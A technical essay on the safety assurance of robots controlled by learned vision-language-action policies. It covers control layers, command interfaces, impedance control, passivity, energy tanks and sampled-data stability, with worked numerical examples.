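# Assurance of robots controlled by learned policies: what classical control, mechanics and real-time systems still guarantee

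## How a learned decision becomes motor torque

Robot assurance means showing, with evidence, that a robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. For most of the history of industrial robots, assurance began with a program in which an engineer had written the arm's path. A safety specialist could read the program, and a fence kept people out of reach. Many newer robots instead use a learned policy, a trained model that maps observations to robot commands. The policy computes each motion from camera images, and nobody can tell from the model's parameters how the robot will move in a kitchen that was not in the training data.

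A robot controlled by a learned policy still relies on controllers, motor drives, gearboxes and protective stops to turn the policy's output into motion, and engineers can work out how these parts behave from equations and data sheets. The separation argument is that if these lower layers keep force, speed and energy within bounds for every possible command, the physical safety of people near the robot can rest on those layers alone, without anyone having to trust the policy. How much safety this argument can guarantee depends on what sits between the model and the motor, which is easiest to see by following one command through those layers.

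### From an instruction to a current

Suppose someone tells a robot with a seven-joint arm to put the cup on the shelf. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large learned policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot actions. Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, write it as a function

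$$\pi_\theta : \mathcal{O} \times \mathcal{L} \times \mathcal{Q} \to \mathcal{A}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of camera observations, $\mathcal{L}$ the set of instructions, $\mathcal{Q}$ the set of the robot's own joint readings, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $\theta$ the trained parameters. For this arm and its gripper, one action is a list of eight numbers. Some models generate subtasks in words before they compute actions. For example, the household robot model in *π0.5* (2025) breaks an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink" into subtasks such as "pick up the cup", then computes actions for the current subtask.

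The policy outputs actions in chunks. An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions produced in one computation, $A_t = (a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1})$. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) set $H$ to 50 and ran some robots at 50 actions a second, so on those robots one chunk holds a second of motion. Its network, with 3.3 billion parameters, starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk in ten steps.

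Chunks exist because large models are slow. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a paper on steering a robotic endoscope, timed several models. One ran 1.5 times a second, the widely used OpenVLA ran 5.2 times, and π0, π0.5 and the paper's own model ran between 14 and 18 times. The paper's model outputs 20 actions per run, which would theoretically give 285 actions a second. The endoscope uses only 20 a second, and all the actions in a chunk are computed from the same input, so the robot acts more often than its policy takes in new information. In a typical case from *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for VLA robustness, the simulated arm consumes an action every 50 ms, while the network runs once every eight actions, or every 400 ms. If somebody bumps the arm between runs, only the controllers underneath can respond before the next run.

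Those controllers need commands far more often than the policy supplies actions, so software has to fill the gaps. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the policy produces 25 actions a second and the arm, a small industrial UR3, takes 125 commands a second, so the software splits each 40 ms action into five evenly spaced sub-steps. The Franka Research 3, an arm built for research laboratories, accepts 1,000 commands a second, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*. If the policy produces 50 actions a second, software must turn each one into 20 set-points, which are the positions, velocities or forces that a lower-level controller has to reach.

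Spacing the set-points evenly may not be enough. Suppose two successive targets for the base joint are 0.500 and 0.520 radians, 20 ms apart. A straight line between them moves the set-point at 1 radian per second (rad/s), well below the 2.62 rad/s that Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* allows for this joint. But if the joint starts from rest, it must reach 1 rad/s within one millisecond, which is an acceleration of 1,000 rad/s². The specification allows only 10 rad/s², so the joint needs at least 100 ms, or five actions, to reach that speed.

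Builders therefore often smooth the policy's output, but the lower layers differ considerably between robots. For two of its four tasks, *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) passes the joint velocities through a trajectory generator before the arm executes them. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026), the policy supplies 30 target poses a second, and inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that put the hand in each pose. A low-pass filter smooths the result, and a 300 Hz loop passes it to the manufacturer's own controller. The robots in *π0.5*, by contrast, send targets at 50 Hz to simple tracking controllers, with no trajectory planning or collision detection in between.

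The tracking controller compares the set-point with the measured joint angle and computes a torque. For the Franka arm, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, give the law as

$$\tau = \tau_c + K_p\,(q_d - q) + K_v\,(\dot q_d - \dot q)$$

where $q_d$ and $q$ are the desired and actual joint angles, the dots mark velocities, $K_p$ is a stiffness, $K_v$ a damping, and $\tau_c$ corrects for Coriolis effects in the moving arm. The law makes the joint behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the set-point. It runs at up to 1 kHz, according to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of how robot policies drive their hardware.

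With a stiffness of 500 newton-metres per radian, chosen here for easy arithmetic, a tracking error of 0.01 radians produces 5 newton-metres (Nm). Suppose the cup catches on the edge of the shelf, so that the joint stops while the set-points keep advancing at 1 rad/s. After 100 ms the error is 0.1 radians and the spring term is 50 Nm. A hand 0.6 m from the joint's axis then pushes with about 83 newtons, roughly the weight of an 8.5 kg load. After about 175 ms the torque reaches 87 Nm, the joint's maximum. The control law has no term for whether the contact was intended. As Zhang and Deng describe it, the torque grows with the error until something yields or a limit trips. At the rates in *LIBERO-RIG*, all of this can happen before the network processes its next image.

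The last step is to convert joint torque into motor current. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, so, ignoring friction, a joint torque $\tau$ needs a current of about $i = \tau/(N k_t)$, where $N$ is the gear ratio and $k_t$ is the motor's torque per ampere. With a gear ratio of 100 and 0.1 Nm per ampere, a joint torque of 5 Nm needs half an ampere. The motor drive regulates this current in an even faster loop, which uses no information about the cup or the shelf.

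### What the lower layers can reject

A learned policy can send commands at several levels of the control stack, and the level determines which bad commands the layers below can catch. The Franka arm, for example, accepts torques, joint positions, joint velocities, and poses or velocities of the end effector (the hand or tool). Franka Robotics publishes the conditions for each type of command, and the arm aborts the motion if a command breaks one of them.

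| The policy writes | What turns it into torque | What the lower layers can check in the command |
|---|---|---|
| End-effector pose | Inverse kinematics, then joint tracking | Reachability; speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the hand; joint angles |
| Joint position | Joint tracking | Joint angle, speed, acceleration and jerk |
| Velocity | Velocity tracking | Speed, acceleration and jerk; closeness to the end of a joint's range |
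| Stiffness, along with a position | Spring-and-damper law with variable coefficients | As for position, plus the permitted range of stiffness |
| Torque | The motor drive | Size and rate of change of the torque |

Position commands give the lower layers the most information, because they specify in advance where the arm should be. At 50 actions a second, the 2.62 rad/s limit means that successive targets can be at most 0.052 radians, or three degrees, apart. A controller can also correct a command in cases where Franka's interface would abort. In *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* (2026), a paper on robotic hands, an optimiser on the real arm searches at each step for the joint velocities that best follow the desired palm motion within limits on joint position, speed and distance from obstacles. These checks concern geometry, however. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and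 colleagues, 2025) points out that a position command into a stiff surface produces large forces, so positions alone are not enough to judge whether a contact is safe.

A velocity command has no end point. If nothing replaces it, it carries the joint to the end of its range, so a limit on speed alone is insufficient. Franka's specification makes the permitted speed depend on the angle that is left. Away from the end of the range the base joint may turn at 2.62 rad/s; closer in, the limit falls to

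$$\dot q_{\max}(q) = \max\!\left(0,\; \sqrt{2 \cdot 6.0\,(q_{\max}-q)} - 0.66\right)$$

The square root is the highest speed from which a joint braking at 6.0 rad/s² can stop before its position limit, and the formula subtracts 0.66 rad/s from it as a margin. The joint may therefore turn toward the limit at up to 0.89 rad/s when it is 0.2 radians away, and may not move any closer once it is within 0.036 radians, or about two degrees.

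Some policies also set the stiffness of the virtual spring, as *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019) proposed for tasks with a lot of contact. Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) gives the adjustable range as 10 to 3,000 newtons per metre. With the set-point 2 cm inside the shelf, the hand pushes steadily with 0.2 newtons at the lowest stiffness and 60 newtons at the highest. A lower layer that caps only the stiffness does not cap the force, because the force is also proportional to the distance between the set-point and the hand.

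Few checks apply to torque commands. Franka Robotics sets only one necessary condition for them, which is that they change by no more than 1,000 Nm per second. At that rate, a command can rise from zero to the base joint's full 87 Nm in 87 ms. The software library also rejects values that are infinite or not numbers, according to *Class Robot*, a documentation page from the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS). A torque command specifies neither position nor speed, so a controller cannot compare it with a limit on either. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023) describes torque as the interface that gives the policy full control over the robot.

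A policy that outputs torques directly removes most of the layers discussed here: the interpolation, the tracking controller, the virtual spring and the checks on commanded motion. The torque limit remains, as does any device that monitors the arm's measured motion and can stop it.

Zhang and Deng find that nearly all imitation-learned and VLA policies output positions, and that only a few output torque, force or stiffness. Ease of learning explains part of this. In *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (2019), policies that output torques learned significantly more slowly than those that sent commands to an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave like a spring and damper, or to a controller that used a model of the arm's dynamics. Zhang and colleagues add a safety reason, which is that references for pose, force or stiffness keep the trade-off between accuracy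 and contact force visible to engineers.

A learned model can also replace the lower layer. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot in which one network outputs joint targets at 200 Hz and another, with 10 million parameters, turns them into actuator commands at 1 kHz. The company says the faster network replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The layers and their rates look familiar, but an engineer can no longer derive the fast layer's behaviour from a control law like the one above.

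### Success, reliability and safety

Sa and colleagues score task success as 1 if the last observation of the run satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. Earlier events do not affect the score, so a robot told to put a cup on the shelf scores 1 even if it knocks a glass off the counter first. For this reason, *Muninn* (2026), a paper on faster motion generation, records success and violations separately. A pick-and-place run succeeds if the object stays in a marked region for two seconds. A run counts as a violation if a joint hits a hard limit or if a lasting tracking error, taken as a sign of unintended contact, triggers an abort.

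Reliability is the rate of success over many runs under stated conditions, so a single demonstration is weak evidence of it. Figure's main video shows its humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company did not give error rates or the number of attempts. Small trials are also weak evidence. *π0.5* averages its results in real homes over ten trials, and even ten successes in ten would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

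Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, which is different from success at a task. An arm that never moves is safe in most settings but never succeeds. An arm that places the cup correctly 999 times in 1,000 may still be unacceptable if it hits someone in the face the other time. Azimi and colleagues rank joint velocity as the best interface for their picking and pushing tasks based on smoothness of motion and task performance, not on how hard the arm would hit a bystander. Their setup does limit speed, however. The network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and on the real arm the software multiplied them by 0.20 for the picking task, so the network could not command a joint to turn faster than 0.2 rad/s.

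That multiplier belongs to an ordinary controller, where limits are settings that anyone who edits the program can change. The ROS documentation shows that the program that runs the policy also sets the torque thresholds at which the Franka arm treats a contact as a collision. Franka Robotics supplies optional functions that adjust a command to fit the interface's limits. The rate limiter is off by default in one documented version of the control call and on in another.

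A safety function, such as a protective stop, is one whose failure raises risk and whose reliability is therefore rated. The July 2026 Franka data sheet lists the emergency stop, limits on joint speed and hand speed, and a limit on hand position, all at Performance Level d, a grade from the standard for safety-related machine controls. It gives a probability of failure below $10^{-7}$ per hour, or less than one failure in about 1,100 years of continuous running, but certification was still in progress. The rated functions include stops and limits on speed, position and distance, but no limit on force. On system software older than version 5.10, the 1 kHz interface could not control the arm while the rated limits on hand position or hand speed were configured, so anyone using that interface had to do without both.

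### The argument in five premises

Zhang and colleagues describe an arrangement close to the one that the separation argument needs. A vision or language model plans, compliant controllers carry out the plan, and a filter with hard limits alters the proposed command as little as possible. They present it as a promising design with open problems, and do not claim that it makes the model irrelevant to safety. That stronger conclusion requires five premises:

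1. The lower layers limit force, speed or energy whatever command arrives.
2. Those limits lie below what causes harm.
3. The lower layers enforce them in time.
4. A safe action is always available, and the system can tell when it is needed.
5. Every hazard that matters can be written as a limit on force or motion.

If all five hold, no output of the policy can hurt anyone. The VLA may misread the instruction, mistake a vase for the cup or aim at a point behind the wall, but it will only fail the task. The safety case then does not depend on the VLA's training data, architecture or error rate. A safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for its stated use. Proponents conclude that a developer can retrain or replace the model without redoing this argument.

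This separation is appealing because developers often change models. Black and colleagues train one general model and then train it further for individual tasks such as folding laundry, and each round produces new parameters that could behave differently in some untested situation. Separation also lets different people work on different layers. In *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp*, the hand's builders can tune its speed limits and tracking gains without changing the policy, and the separation argument would also let developers change the policy without changing the layers below it. One company could sell an arm with its safety evidence complete, and another could supply the model.

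A developer relying on testing alone would need about 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show, at 95% confidence, that a policy causes one less than once in $10^7$ hours, the figure on the Franka data sheet. That would take 1,000 robots running day and night almost three and a half years, and the test would have to start again whenever the model was retrained. Under the separation argument, this test is unnecessary because the evidence concerns the arm and controller, which stay the same when the model changes.

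## Impedance control and passivity

When a policy sends positions, how hard the robot pushes against an obstacle depends on the controller that receives them. On many newer arms this is an impedance controller, which supplies the virtual spring and damper described above. Impedance is the relation between a robot's motion and the force it exerts, and engineers usually set it as a stiffness and a damping. Whether the first premise of the separation argument holds depends largely on this virtual spring and who is allowed to change it.

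### Why controlling position or force alone is not enough

The case for impedance control dates from Hogan's *Impedance Control* (1985), which sorts robot tasks by the mechanical work exchanged between the robot and its surroundings. Work is force times displacement. A spray-painting robot meets almost no resistance, so it does almost no work on its surroundings, and its controller can regulate position alone. A tool sliding along a rigid, frictionless surface does no work either, because there is no force along the surface and no motion into it. Its controller can regulate position along the surface and force into it. Drilling, grinding and bending require the robot to do work on the material. Hogan argued that controlling position, velocity or force is inadequate for such tasks, because none of these quantities determines the work exchanged.

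Power at a contact is force times velocity, and no single system can set both. A robot can set how hard it pushes a door or how fast the door moves, and the door's mass and friction determine the other. The controller can still set the relation between force and velocity. *Impedance and Interaction Control* (Hogan and Buerger, 2005) defines mechanical impedance as an operator that takes the velocity at a contact point as input and gives the force there as output. Admittance is the reverse, with force as input and velocity as output. Unlike force and motion, impedance depends only on the robot and not on what it touches, so an engineer can specify it without knowing which object a learned policy will reach for.

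Contact can also make a stable robot unstable. Hogan and Buerger give the example of a position controller with an integral term, which pushes harder the longer an error lasts. For a robot of mass $m$ and friction $b$ that holds an object of mass $m_e$, the integral gain must satisfy

$$K_I < \frac{b\,K_P}{m+m_e}$$

where $K_P$ is the proportional gain. Suppose the robot has a mass of 5 kg, friction of 20 newton-seconds per metre (N·s/m) and a proportional gain of 500 N/m. With its hand empty, it is stable up to an integral gain of 2,000. An engineer who sets the gain to 1,000 seems to have a comfortable margin, but the margin is gone once the robot picks up an object of 5 kg. Most robots are much heavier than their payloads, which is why this failure is rare in practice.

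In the chapter's other example, a robot with force feedback and a slightly flexible structure is stable in free space but becomes unstable when it touches a sufficiently stiff spring, even without a policy error. If the chapter's numbers are in standard units, the oscillation doubles in size about every third of a second.

### The control law and the force it allows

The usual form of impedance control is

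$$F = K\,(x_d - x) + D\,(\dot x_d - \dot x)$$

Here $x_d$ is the set-point, $x$ the measured position of the hand, $K$ the stiffness, $D$ the damping and $F$ the force that the motors are commanded to produce at the hand.

In admittance control, the reverse of impedance control, a sensor measures the contact force, the software calculates how a virtual mass, spring and damper would move under that force, and a stiff position controller carries out the motion. This suits heavily geared arms that a person cannot push by hand. Hogan nevertheless argued that the robot should be the impedance, because most objects are masses or fixed obstacles, which a robot can always push but cannot always move. If the robot also imposes a motion when it meets a wall, that motion is incompatible with the wall's constraint unless something between them yields.

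Force control regulates the force itself. A pure force command cannot hold a mass in place, because nothing pulls the mass back after a disturbance. If contact with the surface is lost, a constant 10 N command will also accelerate a hand with an effective mass of 4 kg from rest to 1.25 m/s in half a second.

Some learned policies do command forces. *Contact-Aware Imitation Learning Through Contact Factorization* (Hong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that draws the letter S on fragile objects such as paper cups. The policy outputs the pressing force as a fraction of a maximum that the engineers set, and a controller regulates position along the surface and force into it. The software clips the fraction to between 0 and 1, so the commanded pressing force cannot exceed the maximum. The clip limits the actual force on the cup less reliably, because that force also depends on a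 second network's estimate of the surface direction.

Under impedance control, a policy commands force indirectly, through the distance between the hand and the set-point. If the policy places the set-point 10 cm behind a surface, the hand presses steadily with 50 newtons at a stiffness of 500 N/m. At 3,000 N/m, the top of the Franka arm's range, the control law gives 300 newtons. Hogan calls the set-point a virtual position because the hand need not be able to reach it. The control law does not limit how far behind a surface a policy can place the set-point.

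The remedy is to clamp the error. Before applying the law, the controller moves the set-point closer to the hand so that

$$|x_d - x| \le \frac{F_{\max}}{K}$$

Clamping the distance between the set-point and the robot's actual position keeps the spring term within 50 newtons, whatever the policy outputs. The set-point may be up to 10 cm away at a stiffness of 500 N/m and about 1.7 cm away at 3,000 N/m.

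The damping term needs a limit too. For a hand with an effective mass of 4 kg, a stiffness of 500 N/m and damping of 89 N·s/m bring the hand to rest without oscillation. If the set-point moves into a wall at 0.5 m/s while the hand is stationary, the damping term adds 45 N to the spring's 50 N. A controller can avoid this by capping the sum of the two forces, or by damping the hand's own velocity instead of its velocity relative to the set-point. Without either measure, the arm's torque limit still caps the force, but at a high level. The Franka base joint's limit of 87 Nm allows a push of 145 N at 0.6 m from its axis, and more closer in.

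The same analysis applies to many policies that seem to have nothing to do with impedance. Policies that teach legged robots to walk commonly output joint angles, and a proportional-derivative law turns each angle into a torque. In the lecture slides Hogan, in *Interaction Stability*, derives the joint torques for a hand attached to a virtual spring:

$$\tau = J^{\top}\left[K\,(x_d - x) - D\,\dot x\right]$$

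The Jacobian matrix $J$ relates joint velocities to hand velocities. If the spring acts on the joint angles instead, $J$ becomes the identity matrix, and the law becomes the proportional-derivative law, $\tau = K_p(q_d - q) - K_d\,\dot q$. A joint that follows this law therefore has an impedance. A knee with a stiffness of 40 Nm per radian and a shin of 0.25 m gives the foot a stiffness of 640 N/m at right angles to the shin.

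In such robots, the policy controls force through the error between the target and actual joint angles. If the knee needs 30 Nm to support the body, the policy must set the target 0.75 radians (43 degrees) beyond the angle it expects the joint to reach. Clamping the error therefore limits the torque, and a clamp tight enough to protect a bystander may leave the robot unable to stand.

### Passivity and stable contact

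Limiting the steady force does not rule out oscillation. The main tool against oscillation is passivity, the property of a system that cannot give out more energy than it has stored and received. If $F_{\text{ext}}$ is the force that the surroundings exert on the hand and $E_0$ is the energy stored at the start, a passive robot satisfies

$$\int_0^t F_{\text{ext}}\,\dot x\,\mathrm{d}s \;\ge\; -E_0$$

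for every motion and every duration. The left side is the energy that has flowed into the robot. It can be negative, but never by more than the initial store. A real spring with a fixed anchor is passive in this sense, and so is a real damper. A motor with a power supply is not, unless its controller makes it behave like one of them.

Passivity guarantees stable contact by an energy argument. When the hand touches an object, whatever power leaves one enters the other, so contact creates no energy. If both are passive and some damping is present, their combined energy can only fall, and the motion dies away at the point of lowest energy. The argument does not require knowing the object's mass, stiffness or shape, which is useful for a robot whose policy may pick up anything in a house. Hogan also shows that the result holds despite errors in the controller's model of the arm's geometry, provided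 that the model is consistent with itself, so it can cover contact in unexpected places, such as on the forearm.

A passive system can still be unstable. In Hogan's counterexample, two beads have opposite charges; one is fixed and the other can slide along a wire. The pair is passive, but the free bead accelerates toward the fixed one instead of settling. The proof of stable contact therefore also assumes that the energy has a minimum, that the arm has no spare joints and that the set-point is at rest. A seven-joint arm has one more joint than it needs to place its hand, so its elbow can move even when a virtual spring holds the hand.

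A policy violates the assumption about the set-point as soon as it moves the hand. In the 1985 paper, Hogan assumed that a supervisor would plan each movement and not use sensor data to adjust its commands during the movement. An action chunk fits this description until the next chunk arrives. The policy then computes new set-points from images and joint readings that the contact has already affected. This makes the policy part of a feedback loop, and nobody has shown that the policy is passive.

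### How a policy adds energy

The effect of a moving set-point or a changing stiffness follows from a short calculation. Let $m$ be the hand's effective mass, which is the mass that the robot presents at a given contact point and direction. Let $e = x - x_d$, and let the damper resist the hand's own velocity. Then

$$m\ddot x = F_{\text{ext}} - K e - D\dot x$$

The stored energy is the kinetic energy plus the energy of the virtual spring, $V = \tfrac12 m\dot x^2 + \tfrac12 K e^2$. Differentiating it and substituting the equation of motion gives

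$$\dot V = F_{\text{ext}}\dot x \;-\; D\dot x^2 \;-\; K e\,\dot x_d \;+\; \tfrac12\dot K e^2$$

The first term is the power supplied by the surroundings, and the second is the power removed by the damper. If the set-point and the stiffness are constant, the last two terms are zero and the robot is passive. The term $-K e\,\dot x_d$ is positive when the set-point moves away from the hand and stretches the spring. The term $\tfrac12\dot K e^2$ is positive when the stiffness rises while the spring is stretched. The motors supply this energy, and the policy determines when. If the damper resists velocity relative to the set-point, there is a further term, $D\dot x\dot x_d$, which can also add energy.

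Suppose the hand rests against a shelf while the policy moves the set-point 10 cm behind it. At 500 N/m, the virtual spring holds 2.5 joules. If the hand slips off the edge, that energy can accelerate an effective mass of 4 kg to about 1.1 m/s. At 3,000 N/m, the spring holds 15 joules, enough for 2.7 m/s. These speeds ignore damping, which would lower them.

Clamping the error limits this energy to $F_{\max}^2/(2K)$, so a softer spring can store more. With a force limit of 50 N, the maximum is 2.5 J at a stiffness of 500 N/m and only 0.42 J at 3,000 N/m. A soft hand gives a person more room to move away, but if something blocks the hand and then gives way, the hand moves further and faster than a stiff one would.

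Changing the stiffness can add energy even when nothing moves. If the spring is stretched by 5 cm, raising $K$ from 500 to 2,000 N/m adds

$$\tfrac12\,(2000-500)\,(0.05)^2 \approx 1.9\ \text{joules}$$

This is enough to bring 4 kg to about 1 m/s. Damping cannot offset it while the hand is at rest, because the damping term is zero at zero velocity. If a person pushes the hand in at the low stiffness and the controller raises the stiffness before it springs back, the person puts in 0.6 joules and gets back 2.5. Each cycle delivers a net 1.9 joules for as long as the motors have power. This can happen even when every stiffness in the cycle is within the permitted range.

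### Energy tanks

A fixed stiffness avoids this problem, but many tasks need one stiffness for moving and another for touching. Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi (2013), in *A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness*, considered a needle passing through layers of the body, where the surgeon's stiffness differs from layer to layer. They tested their method on a seven-joint arm with a mock-up of the procedure. Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, applied energy tanks to surgical robots more broadly.

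An energy tank is a number in the controller's software that records how much energy the commands may still add. Write $P = -Ke\,\dot x_d + \tfrac12\dot K e^2$ for the power that the requested changes would add. A basic tank works like this:

1. An engineer chooses the tank's starting level, its ceiling and its floor.
2. At every control step, the software credits the tank with the energy that the damper has removed, unless the tank is full.
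3. It subtracts the energy that the requested change in set-point or stiffness would add.
4. If this would take the tank below its floor, the controller scales the change down or keeps the old set-point and stiffness.

In symbols, the tank's energy $T_e$ changes as $\dot T_e = \sigma D\dot x^2 - P$, where $\sigma$ is 1 while the tank has room and 0 when it is full. Adding this to the equation for $\dot V$ cancels the troublesome terms:

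$$\dot V + \dot T_e = F_{\text{ext}}\dot x - (1-\sigma)D\dot x^2 \;\le\; F_{\text{ext}}\dot x$$

The robot and tank together are therefore passive, however the policy chooses its commands.

Suppose the tank starts at 1 joule, with a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 3. A person moves the hand and the damper removes 1 joule, which brings the tank to 2. The policy can now make the stiffness change from the previous example, which takes 1.9 joules. A second such change would bring the tank below its floor, so the controller rejects it. When the policy drives the hand through free space at a steady speed, the moving set-point adds as much energy as the damper removes, so the tank's level stays the same.

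The tank limits the total energy available, but all of it can be released at once. A full tank in this example can release 2.9 joules in one control step, enough to bring 4 kg to 1.2 m/s. An engineer can also limit power; at 5 watts, the same release would take almost 0.6 seconds. The tank's energy ceiling must also suit the task. A very large tank provides no protection because it never rejects anything, while a small one can run out halfway through a movement and leave the robot holding a needle in place. The alternative is to add damping. However, Benzi and Secchi (2021) note in *A Null-space based Approach for a Safe and Effective Human-Robot Collaboration* that keeping a time-varying admittance passive can require extra damping that serves no purpose in the task, and that people working with the robot can feel it.

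### What passivity does not guarantee

A passive robot can still push very hard. A spring of stiffness $K$ that holds energy $E$ exerts a force of $\sqrt{2KE}$, so 1 joule produces 32 newtons at 500 N/m and 141 newtons at 10,000 N/m. An energy limit bounds the force only if stiffness is also limited. In their survey of safe learning for contact tasks, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining passivity with explicit force limits.

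The guarantee also covers only passive surroundings, and people are not strictly passive. A wall can return only the energy the robot has put into it, but someone gripping the robot's hand can add energy with their muscles for minutes. A person who stiffens their arm in alarm or tries to steady the robot acts as a second controller in the feedback loop.

Buerger (2005), in *Stable, High-Force, Low-Impedance Robotic Actuators for Human-Interactive Machines*, considers passivity both too conservative and insufficient for stability when a robot is in contact with human limbs. Requiring passivity protects against every passive object, including masses and springs the robot will never meet, which can severely limit performance. Buerger was designing robots for physical therapy, which must produce large forces yet yield easily to a patient. Strong force feedback makes a heavy actuator feel light,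 but it can make contact unstable. Buerger therefore replaced the passivity requirement with a range of models of the human arm and searched for controller settings that were stable for the whole range. In simulations and experiments, the resulting controller performed better and remained stable in contact.

This trade-off is sensible for a therapy robot, because its designers know that it will be attached to an arm. It suits the separation argument less well, because the proof would hold only for objects in the chosen range. A general-purpose policy may press the robot against a person, a window or a heavy door on loose hinges, and changing the policy could bring the robot into contact with objects outside that range. Requiring passivity reduces performance, but the proof then does not depend on what the policy makes the robot touch.

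### Sampling and delay

The calculations so far assume that the controller acts continuously. A digital controller measures the position every $T$ seconds, computes a force and holds that force until the next measurement. If the hand moves at velocity $v$, the measurement in use is on average $T/2$ seconds old, so the spring force corresponds to a position that the hand has already left:

$$F \approx -K\left(x - \tfrac{vT}{2}\right) = -Kx + \tfrac{KT}{2}\,v$$

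The last term pushes in the direction of motion. It acts as a damper with the wrong sign and adds energy on every cycle, so physical friction has to remove that energy. Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems Application to haptic interfaces*, studied this problem for devices that let a person feel virtual objects. For a simulated spring and damper, their condition for passivity is

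$$b > \frac{KT}{2} + |B|$$

where $b$ is the device's physical damping and $B$ is the damping that the computer simulates. A stiffness of 10,000 N/m with no simulated damping needs 5 N·s/m of physical damping if the controller runs every millisecond. If it runs every 20 ms, it needs 100. Simulated damping makes the requirement stricter, because the computer estimates velocity from past positions. During a fast vibration the estimate comes so late that the simulated damper pushes with the motion instead of against it.

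Roberts, Moore and Colgate, in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, have since supplied a rigorous proof, as the original derivation left one step unjustified. The general condition for a controller with transfer function $H$ is

$$b > \frac{T}{2}\,\frac{\operatorname{Re}\{(1-e^{-j\omega T})\,H(e^{j\omega T})\}}{1-\cos\omega T}$$

at every frequency $\omega$ up to $\pi/T$. For a pure spring, $H = K$, the fraction reduces to $K$ and leaves $KT/2$. If the force arrives a whole number of samples late, the condition becomes $b > KT/2 + K t_d$, where $t_d$ is the delay. At 500 N/m and 1 ms, a delay of 10 ms raises the required damping from 0.25 to 5.25 N·s/m. Roberts and colleagues also allow for people who are not fully passive, which requires only a slight change to the condition. In the simplest case, if a person at worst acts like a negative damper of 3 N·s/m, the device needs 3 N·s/m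 more.

The model covers one axis and ignores noise, sensor and amplifier dynamics, and nonlinear effects, but it explains why separating a slow policy from a fast controller matters. If the impedance law runs at 1 kHz beneath a 50 Hz policy, the spring reacts to contact every millisecond. If the policy outputs torques instead, the force updates only every 20 ms, which becomes the new value of $T$. A missed deadline has a similar effect because the controller holds an old force for longer.

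*A novel theory for sampled data system passivity* presents a way to connect a physical system to a simulated one that preserves passivity at any sampling time. The force is constant between samples, so the energy exchanged is exactly that force times the distance moved. The software can calculate this energy at the next sample and correct for any excess.

### When a vision-language model sets the stiffness

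Choosing a good stiffness requires some knowledge of the task, so one option is to leave the choice to a learned model. *OmniVIC* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to set the stiffness and damping, while π0 supplies the motion. The vision-language model receives the instruction, the hand's velocity, the measured force and a label for the current phase of the task, along with records of the five most similar moments from earlier successful runs. It is prompted to set high stiffness in free motion and low stiffness in contact.

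The tests used ten simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot manipulation, with 50 runs per task. A run failed if the contact force exceeded 30 newtons on three consecutive steps, even if the robot completed the task. The success rate was 27.0% with π0's standard controller, at a fixed stiffness of 150 N/m, and 61.4% with OmniVIC. Reusing the retrieved settings without having the model adapt them helped much less; the full method succeeded 1.59 times as often as that version.

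Low stiffness was probably not the whole explanation. At 150 N/m, the spring force reaches 30 newtons only when the set-point is 20 cm from the hand, so many of the baseline's violations may have come from impacts, damping or the way the simulator scales its gains. On a real Franka arm, the model set stiffnesses between 300 and 1,000 N/m, all higher than the simulated baseline's. A constant 1,000 N/m pushed a drawer too hard and a constant 300 N/m could not overcome its friction, while OmniVIC closed it in all five trials without exceeding the force limit. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

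*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, adds a faster safeguard. The vision-language model updates the stiffness about once a second, the VLA supplies motion about three times a second, and the impedance controller runs at 1,000 Hz. When the measured force passes a threshold, the impedance controller multiplies the stiffness by a factor as low as 0.2. The team tested the system on eight simulated contact tasks with the VLAs π0, RDT-1B and OpenVLA-oft. Under the same 30-newton rule, average success rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, and seven of the eight tasks improved.

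Both papers report fewer force violations and plot individual runs in which the force stays below the limit. Neither paper counts runs that exceeded the force limit separately from runs that only failed to finish the task. The success rates are therefore evidence that adaptive stiffness helps, but they don't show how often the robot exceeded the limit.

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* argues that the vision-language model is not on the safety-critical path, because the 1,000 Hz controller handles abnormal contact. The controller's equations do not fully support this version of the separation argument. If the model sets the stiffness to 1,000 N/m, the safeguard can reduce it only to 200 N/m, and a set-point 20 cm behind a surface then still produces a force of 40 N. When the measured force drops, the safeguard's scaling factor returns to 1 and the stiffness rises again, possibly while the virtual spring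 is still stretched. Raising the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m at a stretch of 5 cm adds 1 J of energy to the spring.

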